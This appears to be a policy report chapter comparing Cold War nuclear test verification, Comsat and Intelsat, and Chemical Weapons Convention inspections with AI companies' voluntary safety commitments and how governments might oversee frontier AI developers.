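Many of the American scientists in the experiment worked for contractors and were not civil servants. The Department of Energy owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, but contractors ran them. The University of California had managed Los Alamos since 1943 and Livermore since 1952. AT&T, a telephone company with ordinary shareholders, had run Sandia since 1949 without a profit or fee. Sandia engineered the non-nuclear parts of weapons.

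The government could commit these laboratories to the experiment even though they were under private management. It controlled the money and the secrets, as it did with other weapons contractors, and it also owned the sites and the nuclear devices. AT&T could give up its contract, as it did in 1993, but it owned no property at Sandia that it could withhold from a Soviet delegation. A public-private AI project would not automatically give the state the same power, because a company could withdraw and keep its models.

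A scientist's employer had little bearing on how they worked with the Soviets, as the University of California's staff show. In February 1987 Velikhov invited experts from Los Alamos and Livermore, both run by the university, to a Moscow workshop on measuring yields, but they did not attend. Later that year the US government sent laboratory specialists to Geneva to discuss the same subject with Soviet counterparts. By then, seismologists from Scripps, which was also part of the university, had been travelling to Kazakhstan for months with foundation money.

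The tests led to further contacts between the laboratories. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, and Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, later exchanged visits and organised cooperation between Russian and American laboratories. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the cooperation included protecting nuclear materials from theft. Cochran recalled that once those exchanges began, "we were no longer needed." In the mid-1990s, American laboratories started a smaller exchange with China on arms control and the security of nuclear materials. It ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

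### What the private group could and could not do

The NRDC moved much faster than the governments. Within six weeks of signing the agreement, it had found money, recruited a team and placed instruments near a test site that American scientists had never been able to monitor at close range. The project produced data that other scientists could use, so it went further than a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments, as some now do about AI.

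It also set a precedent. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a programme with the Soviet Academy to install more seismic stations. The US Air Force later took over funding for the Scripps team. The White House had rejected a similar proposal for government stations the year before.

The group's influence on arms control is harder to judge. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests, and the NRDC attributed the vote partly to its project. Congress dropped the measure two months later in negotiations between the House and the Senate. Physics Today said the project might have helped bring the governments back to negotiations, and Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian history of the Soviet–American project, claim more firmly that its results helped end the deadlock. But the talks began with the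 verification of large tests, as the Reagan administration had wanted, whereas the NRDC had sought a complete ban.

Only the governments could invite foreign scientists to measure a nuclear explosion, or reveal the yields of past tests for calibration. They could also promise lasting access. When the Soviet government ordered the NRDC stations to shut down during its tests, the group had no right to object, because it had already agreed that it did not need to record them. Under the 1990 protocol, a government that blocked a measurement the other side was entitled to make would have broken a treaty.

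## Comsat and Intelsat: a private company under a treaty

The Communications Satellite Corporation, known as Comsat, sold shares to the public and expected to make money, unlike AT&T, which ran the Sandia weapons laboratory without profit and owned nothing there. From 1964 Comsat was also the American member of Intelsat, an international consortium that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. Comsat is probably the clearest Cold War example of a government committing a shareholder-owned company to an international programme.

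### Why Congress created a company

AT&T might well have built the first system itself. It handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, and in the summer of 1960 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite network. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, explains in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) why the government objected. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

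The Kennedy administration wanted to serve those countries because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there. It also wanted a quick success in space after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple, even portable, ground stations.

Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could deal with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought a public system would have to wait for legislation. Congress eventually passed a bill to create a private company. Opponents had filibustered it in the Senate, partly over whether it protected American foreign policy interests, according to an interview by the COMSAT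 History Project.

### What the Act let the government do

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* reserved half of Comsat's shares for FCC-approved telecommunications carriers. The public could buy the rest, initially for no more than $100 a share, and no public investor could hold more than 10% of the voting stock. The offering raised $200 million, and investors asked for more shares than Comsat offered.

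Of the board's fifteen directors, the carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which stopped AT&T from choosing all six of the carriers' directors. The President also named the incorporators, who formed the first board, and had to approve the company's articles of incorporation. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's president, had been Under Secretary of the Air Force when the Act passed, as he recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph V. Charyk* (1985).

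The government's three directors could not outvote the other twelve, so its influence depended more on its other powers. The Act required the President to supervise Comsat's relations with foreign governments and international bodies, as far as was appropriate to keep them consistent with American foreign policy. An executive order of January 1965 passed this task to the Secretary of State, according to The IT Law Wiki. Comsat had to notify the State Department whenever it entered business negotiations with a foreign body. The department had to advise it on foreign policy, but the Act did not expressly require Comsat to take the advice.

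The FCC regulated Comsat's rates and approved the technical characteristics of its satellites. After the first share issue, Comsat needed the FCC's permission to sell more stock or borrow money. If the Secretary of State advised that the national interest required a satellite link to a particular foreign place, the FCC had to begin proceedings to make Comsat and the carriers provide it. Unlike an export licence, this procedure could require Comsat to provide a service it might not have wanted to offer.

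If Comsat acted against the Act's purposes, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to stop it. Those purposes included contributing to "world peace and understanding", which would have given a judge little precise guidance. Congress also reserved the right to amend or repeal the Act at any time.

### One agreement for governments, another for operators

Intelsat began with two agreements that opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Both texts appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). In the first, governments agreed to cooperate on a single global system. Each government then either signed the second, the Special Agreement, or designated "a communications entity, public or private" to sign it. The United States designated Comsat, Japan designated the company Kokusai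 Denshin Denwa, and Britain designated its Postmaster General.

The Special Agreement set out the operators' financial and technical duties. The agreement between governments could not take effect for a country until its government or operator had signed the Special Agreement. If a government withdrew, its operator automatically left too, but still owed its share of contracts already placed. An operator that paid late owed 6% interest, and after three months it lost its rights.

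Neither agreement specified how a government should control its operator. The first agreement left that relationship to "the applicable domestic law". The other members therefore had to rely on the 1962 Act for assurance that Comsat would do what the US government had promised.

Comsat's initial share was 61.0%. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Each operator's share set its part of the costs, its ownership of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. On the original cost estimate of $200 million, Comsat owed $122 million. New members could take no more than 17% between them, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, probably by mistake, since the shares in the treaty add up to 100% only with 61.0%.

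The committee made ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so Comsat could win them alone if enough other members attended. Major decisions, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support beyond Comsat's own votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at first Comsat also needed a European partner. For some decisions about the initial system, the requirement fell to 8.5 after sixty days of deadlock, so those three countries were then enough. Comsat could always block a major decision. Forethought reports that, in practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

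Comsat also managed Intelsat. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, selected contractors and operated the system. The committee set general policy and had to approve Comsat's management fee and any contract above $500,000. Comsat had the largest vote on the committee, so it helped decide its own fee, although that decision also required support from other members.

The operators also agreed to share technical results. Unless the committee decided otherwise, each new contract had to give all members access to the inventions and data that came directly from the work. Members could use these without royalties, but only for the Intelsat system, and the royalty-free rule did not cover information about rockets. The committee would also try to secure fair terms for members who needed technology that a contractor already owned and had built into the work.

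### Commercial and diplomatic aims

The government's plans conflicted with AT&T's business even after Comsat was created. AT&T could own Comsat shares, but it also earned money from undersea cables. Companies planned to expand cable capacity greatly by 1966, which might have undermined Intelsat's finances. According to Forethought, the government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever both were feasible.

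European governments wanted work for their own industries. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for a meeting with European governments in Rome, listed among its aims a chance for qualified foreign firms to compete for contracts. Under the 1964 agreement, the committee and Comsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread contracts among countries in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable. This rule protected Comsat from paying more for diplomatic reasons, but it also favoured American manufacturers, who had a large technical lead.

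Officials disagreed with Comsat over whether Europe should have satellites of its own. In 1968, as Intelsat's members prepared to negotiate a permanent agreement, European governments proposed letting a country, or a compact group of countries with economic or cultural ties, set up a separate system after consulting Intelsat, without needing its approval. O'Malley's *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968), a memo for the head of the White House telecommunications office, shows how the government decided what to tell Comsat. John Johnson of Comsat recommended that the government instruct the company to vote for the proposal. A State Department official was inclined to disagree. O'Malley wanted the government to instruct Comsat to vote against it, and preferred to leave the question to a conference the following February.

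The memo contains recommendations, so it does not establish how Comsat eventually voted. But both Comsat and the officials assumed that the government could instruct the company. In this case Comsat was more accommodating to the Europeans than the officials, who feared that if the heaviest users built their own satellites, smaller countries would receive poor service and Intelsat might break up.

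O'Malley's superior, James O'Connell, sent Leonard Marks, another senior official, his own advice on a planned assembly of Intelsat members. He wanted the U.S. government to tell Comsat to vote to limit the assembly to operators, because governments might use it to outvote the largest users and weaken Intelsat as "a commercial, non-political entity".

O'Connell also described a way to put pressure on other governments. No country could set up a regional system without launch services, and the United States could refuse to launch satellites whose use conflicted with Intelsat's objectives. He advised against promising even Canada a launch without safeguards for Intelsat, because France would then ask for the same. NASA had already offered to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, as an experiment. A French official welcomed the offer but regretted that it seemed to exclude regular government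 traffic.

The United States later softened this position. The State Department assured European governments that its offer of launches would apply unless the relevant Intelsat body had made a negative finding, "regardless of the position taken by the U.S. in the vote". The US government might therefore still launch a European satellite that Comsat had opposed in Intelsat.

The permanent agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) kept the separate texts for governments and operators. It made Intelsat a legal entity that owned the satellites, and it tied each operator's investment to its use of the system. Despite O'Connell's advice, it created an Assembly of Parties in which every government had one vote, although on many subjects the assembly could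 only make recommendations. The American vote could no longer exceed 40%, and Comsat gave up its role as manager by 1979. The 1964 agreement had required any permanent arrangement to safeguard the operators' investments, but had not guaranteed that Comsat would remain manager.

### How far AI companies resemble Comsat

Forethought regards Intelsat as a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for joint work on a technology with both commercial and strategic value, which satellites had. A shared AI safety agenda would be a smaller project than building AGI, but it would still need commitments from companies. The government had several advantages in dealing with Comsat that it lacks with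 AI developers.

According to a later US Senate committee report, Congress established Comsat by statute to carry the investment risk of the government's plans for Intelsat and to act as the American signatory. Under the Act, the President would supervise the company's foreign relations, and investors could read this before they bought shares. AI companies, by contrast, had investors, products and charters before any government proposed such a role for them. Congress could still impose duties on them by law, as governments did with existing chemical firms under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

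AI companies also lack Comsat's exclusive position. The Act allowed separate satellites for the government's own needs, but Comsat was the only American company in Intelsat, and American carriers leased their channels from it. This position compensated its shareholders for accepting political supervision. The United States now has several frontier developers, and Intelsat allowed only one signatory per country. The US government would have to favour one company over its competitors or change the design so that several could sign. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which draws heavily on Intelsat, proposes giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI. Governments would then have to stop existing companies from doing work that is now central to their business.

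The government's control of launches has a partial equivalent in export controls on AI chips. These controls give it some influence over foreign countries, much as the refusal to launch did in 1968. They give it less influence over a company that already has its chips in an American data centre, because AI companies train their models on privately owned chips, whereas Comsat needed the government's rockets to put a satellite into orbit.

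Revenue may be an even greater difference. Intelsat charged for the use of its satellites, and the fees were meant to cover operating costs and give the operators a return on their capital. Safety research may help a company sell its models, but it brings in no fees for participants to divide. Governments would probably have to pay for much of a shared agenda or make participation compulsory.

Some of Intelsat's rules would suit AI companies better than its overall structure would. A jointly funded safety project could let every participant use the results for safety work free of charge, while each company kept the technology it had brought. It could also exempt particularly sensitive information from sharing, as Intelsat did with rockets. The participants could put these terms in ordinary research contracts, without a state-created company.

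Intelsat offers less guidance on cooperation with a rival, because the US government committed Comsat to a programme with its allies and the Soviet Union stayed out. The United States negotiated mainly with those allies and kept the early talks out of the United Nations, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. Any state in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat, but votes depended on estimates of international telephone traffic. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so Moscow could have expected little influence. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

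## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the chemical industry

Congress could write Comsat's duties into law before the company had any shareholders, but the diplomats who negotiated a ban on chemical weapons had to deal with an industry that was already large and private. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, with about a third of the world's production capacity, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study of how the treaty would affect American business. Earlier arms control had hardly affected private companies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, let Soviet inspectors into only two contractor-run American factories.

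The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Nearly all their ingredients also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in a single chemical step. To check that nobody was diverting such chemicals, governments had to let foreign inspectors into commercial plants whose owners feared industrial espionage.

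### Why the industry supported a treaty

American chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas during the First World War, once opposed this kind of agreement. They successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputations.

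The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members came to own more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made the weapons, so they had no weapons sales to lose. The association also expected better terms if it helped write the treaty, and it knew that opposing the ban would look bad.

The talks in Geneva had begun in the early 1970s and moved very slowly. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran made a ban more urgent, and the end of the Cold War made one easier to negotiate. In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and chemical companies. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and those from industry represented about 95% of the world's chemical production. The industry delegates declared their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare"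 and called for a treaty. An Australian delegate said the industry had never before made a joint statement "on anything", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Iran and Iraq joined the pledge, while Libya and Syria boycotted the conference.

The pledge was not binding, but the conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and helped to shape the inspection rules. Will Carpenter, who led the American association's working group, said that it had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality". Meanwhile, governments rehearsed inspections at home. The papers of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, include reports from the winter of 1989–90 on trial inspections by Egypt and France. The French trial was the country's second. Through such trials, officials could learn what inspectors needed to see before any treaty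 obliged companies to show it.

In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. Under the draft, inspectors would visit plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed opening any plant that could make warfare agents or their ingredients to random inspection, provided the rules protected trade secrets. This would spread the burden more evenly among countries and make it riskier to cheat in an ordinary plant. The negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government had favoured it at first but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing countries feared for their young industries.

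The United States accepted strict verification in 1991 over the objections of some American chemical firms (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that military secrets had caused the negotiators much more trouble than commercial ones.

### Schedules and thresholds

The Convention bans any toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, unless someone makes it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. Inspectors need something more definite to decide which plants to visit, so the Convention also sorts particular chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their final ingredients, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial use, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

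| Category | Examples | Yearly output that a company must report | Yearly output that allows inspection | Notice of a routine inspection | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | 100 grams | Any declared facility | 24 hours | Depends on the site's agreement |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
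| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Only states are parties to the Convention, so each government has to pass domestic laws that require its chemical companies to comply, a step known as national implementation. It must also set up a national authority to collect companies' declarations and deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international agency in The Hague that carries out inspections.

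The United States took more than two years to do this. It became a party when the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 (OPCW, 2025). Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* eighteen months later, and the President divided the work among federal agencies only in June 1999, in an order that appears in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. For more than a year, the US government lacked the law it needed to fully keep its promises to other countries about inspections.

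### One plant, from declaration to report

An American company that makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers would exceed both the 1-tonne reporting threshold and the 10-tonne inspection threshold for this chemical.

Under U.S. Commerce Department rules, the company reports to that department, which can write regulations and obtain warrants. The State Department is the national authority. The government must send the OPCW the company's plans at least 60 days before each year begins and its actual figures within 90 days after the year ends, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. These figures cover production, processing, consumption and trade, so a large ink manufacturer might have to report too.

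The OPCW makes an initial visit and normally concludes a facility agreement with the US government. The agreement lists the areas, equipment, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. The company can help the government prepare to negotiate it. The company can also ask the Defense Department for help preparing for inspectors, which is free for small businesses.

Later the OPCW chooses the plant for a routine inspection, based partly on the risk its chemicals pose. It gives the US government 48 hours' notice, and the government must tell the company within six hours or as soon as possible afterwards. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. The Act bars anyone from the federal environmental or workplace safety agencies from joining them, presumably so that companies need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution case.

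A company selected for inspection can refuse entry without giving a reason. Government officials must then ask a judge for an administrative search warrant, which is easier to obtain than a criminal one. They must show that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly, but they do not need evidence of wrongdoing. If the company still refuses, it faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. A court can order it to comply, and anyone who knowingly obstructs the inspection can go to prison for up to a year. Failing to keep or submit the required records carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000.

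Inside, the inspectors compare the plant and its records with the company's declaration. They can see shipping data, which would show where the thiodiglycol went. They cannot see prices, personnel files or research data unless the Convention requires it.

The company may also have a secret process in the next room. Managed access means inspection rules that let a site hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The Convention gives it a formal role at plants in the fourth category and in challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The thiodiglycol plant has similar protections under the Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. Under Part C of the annex, a government can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and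 unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must work in the least intrusive way they can. The company could therefore cover a secret piece of equipment.

The government must still demonstrate compliance. If the inspectors suspected that the covered equipment was making mustard agent, the company could perhaps show them what went into it and what came out. If they wanted a chemical sample, the company could decide whether its own staff or the inspectors took it.

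The inspectors then write a report. According to its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), the OPCW grades the information it holds by how much disclosure could harm a state or company and how much advantage it could give someone else. In 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that future declarations include more information. Only eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

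### What Congress gave the companies and withheld from the inspectors

Before ratification, American companies wanted a simple way to claim compensation if inspectors stole their secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the government would have to accept this liability voluntarily. Congress accepted it in the 1998 Act. A company must give a year's notice before it sues, and during that year the government tries to obtain redress by diplomacy or other means. In court, the company must present initial evidence that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its proprietary information without permission. The government then has to disprove the claim, and it cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from lawsuits.

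The Act also exempts confidential business information from freedom of information requests. Officials and OPCW staff who wilfully leak it can go to prison for up to five years. If the government has to pay compensation for a leak, it must impose sanctions lasting at least ten years on the person responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped.

Other parts of the Act weaken the inspections themselves. One bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 30 approved laboratories in 25 countries for testing environmental samples, and it prefers to have two of them check important results independently, as it did with samples from Ukraine that year. Foreign governments might trust a result about an American plant less if only laboratories in the United States could test the sample.

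The Act also lets the President refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This matters most for challenge inspections, in which a state can ask the OPCW to examine a site that another state never declared. The Convention lets the inspected state manage access but does not give it a general right to refuse. Even if the President agrees to an inspection, an American owner can withhold consent, and the government then needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause, which a foreign government's suspicions may not establish.

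These provisions probably made the law easier for companies and senators to accept. But other countries could demand the same exceptions, and the United States would have little ground to object.

### What the inspections cover

The OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in each of the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, then recovered to 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. Member states have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*.

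At the end of 2024, 5,072 facilities in 80 countries were open to inspection. That year inspectors went to 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities and 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites, so a plant like the thiodiglycol maker's could expect a visit about every five or six years. They visited only 10 of 374 Schedule 3 sites and 137 of 4,441 plants in the fourth category. At that rate, an average plant in the fourth category would wait 32 years between inspections.

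Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024. This is encouraging but weak evidence that nobody cheated. Inspectors chose all 200 sites from those that governments had declared, and took samples at only six. An undeclared plant could escape routine inspection altogether, and no state requested a challenge inspection that year. Because of errors in the declarations, inspectors also went to three plants that did not qualify for inspection.

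The trade figures also have gaps. Member states declared 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, and 567 of them, or 70%, showed discrepancies. Some may be paperwork errors. American law exempts companies from reporting mixtures that contain less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical.

There is less evidence about leaks. The OPCW counted 10 errors by member states in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before. An error is not necessarily a leak, and the figures do not show how many companies lost trade secrets. The OPCW also reported sophisticated cyberattacks aimed at its staff, so company data could be at risk long after an inspection ends. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that inspections might add only slightly to industrial espionage, because spies already had many other methods.

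The Convention's greatest weakness is that it relies on each government to implement it. Syria joined in 2013, and when its president fled in December 2024, the OPCW was still trying to resolve shortcomings in the country's declarations.

### The equivalent for an AI developer

A government could apply much of this system to AI. It could require developers to declare large training runs, appoint an authority to receive the declarations, and admit inspectors to data centres. There are only a few frontier developers, so inspectors could visit each one several times a year.

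Schedules would be harder to draw up for AI than for chemicals. Sarin is the same molecule everywhere, and a laboratory can identify it. Governments have no agreed schedule of dangerous models, and a model's abilities can change when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. Thresholds could be set in computing power instead of tonnes, since developers can measure it and data centre owners can check it. But as training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so governments would have to keep revising the threshold.

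Declarations would be more complicated for AI developers that rent computers from cloud companies, but the Convention offers a partial solution. The maker and a large user of thiodiglycol may both have to report it. Similarly, the cloud company and the developer could each declare the same training run, and an authority could compare their figures. The OPCW's experience with chemical shipments suggests that the two figures would often differ, even when nobody was cheating.

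Inspectors would also face the problem that software is easy to copy. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous class of declared chemical weapons. But a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and 48 hours would be plenty of time to make one. Inspectors might be able to check how a company uses its data centres, but they could hardly prove that it no longer had a particular model.

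Managed access would work best for questions about how a model behaves, because inspectors could run agreed tests on the developer's computers without seeing how the model was built. If they needed to know how it was trained, the evidence might itself be the trade secret. Chemical inspections in the United States largely avoid this problem by excluding research data, but AI inspectors may need research data. The US government would also be at least as reluctant to send a model abroad as to send a chemical sample, because a complete copy would give the recipient the whole product.

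The penalties would need to be much larger, because a fine of $25,000 a day would mean little to a company as large as Alphabet. Congress could easily raise the fine, but it might hesitate to promise compensation for a leaked model that cost billions of dollars to develop.

AI companies also have less reason to welcome inspections than chemical companies did in 1978. Chemical companies had stopped making the weapons the treaty would ban, whereas an AI company's most dangerous model may also be its most valuable product. But AI companies share the chemical companies' interest in fair treatment. American and Chinese developers would each want the other inspected too.

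Trade might be another incentive. The Convention bars exports of Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside it. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought the prospect of looser American export controls would give companies a strong reason to support the treaty. Governments could offer access to advanced AI chips on similar terms.

A treaty for AI that copied the Convention exactly would not produce a shared safety agenda. Chemical companies must disclose certain activities, admit inspectors and refrain from making weapons, but they do not have to assign chemists to a joint project or share what they discover. The Confidentiality Annex helps them keep their discoveries confidential. When the OPCW wanted research in 2024 on how AI could help its own work, it invited proposals rather than ordering companies to do the research. It received 22 and chose four to fund with money from the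 European Union and Britain.

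## Voluntary commitments by AI companies and their duties to shareholders

The chemical industry supported a treaty that governments then enforced through their own laws. AI companies have mostly made promises directly to governments, with no treaty or statute backing them. The White House obtained one set in 2023, Britain and South Korea obtained another in 2024, and President Donald Trump signed a third with six companies in September 2026.

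American company law gives directors much more freedom to agree to costly cooperation than people often assume when they attribute the weakness of such promises to a duty to maximize profit for shareholders. But the law does little to help a government hold directors to what they agreed.

### Three sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into three duties: to make products safe before release, to secure models, and to earn public trust. The companies agreed to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around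 safeguards. They also agreed to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society and committed "generally" to advancing AI safety research. The commitments did not specify a sum of money, a number of staff or a particular research problem.

The original commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so they did not cover new models from a company that had fallen behind the leaders. In September the White House changed them to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The White House created no penalties and no way to monitor compliance.

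Sixteen companies signed the second set of commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the UK government had added more names to its list by February 2025. The original sixteen included Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Of the three sets, only this one had signatories from both the United States and China. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

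The Seoul text is weaker on cooperation. The companies promised "to work toward information sharing" and to give their home governments, "as appropriate", details they could not publish. They could withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if releasing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company would judge this for itself. The text sets no penalty for breaking these commitments and lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

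Trump signed the third set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets, were not among them. The Accord fills one page. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
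- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They did not promise to fund safety research or share its results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The Accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

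A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that mislead them about a company's value. But both kinds of case require a fairly definite statement, and a court would struggle to find that a company had lied about working "toward" something.

### Did companies keep the earlier promises?

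Wang and colleagues broke the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the text. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

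The scores for information sharing are the most relevant to a shared safety agenda. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the researchers found evidence that nine of them shared information with other companies, and that seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

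They did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The second figure must be a mistake, because no company met all three indicators, and even if the other five had each met two, the average would have been below 21%.

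A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and describing security measures in full can help attackers. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no such models.

The study also could not establish whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score would be weak evidence that a government had influenced a company.

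Researchers studying the Seoul promises have mainly examined the frameworks that companies published. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, with results ranging from 8% to 35%. These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not breaches of the Seoul text. Because that text lets companies choose their own thresholds, a company could publish a poor framework on time and still keep its promise.

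At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. The company said it was meeting its public commitments. The Seoul text did not provide a body to hear such complaints.

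### What the Accord's signatories have done

Anthropic and OpenAI have been the first to act on outside evaluation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

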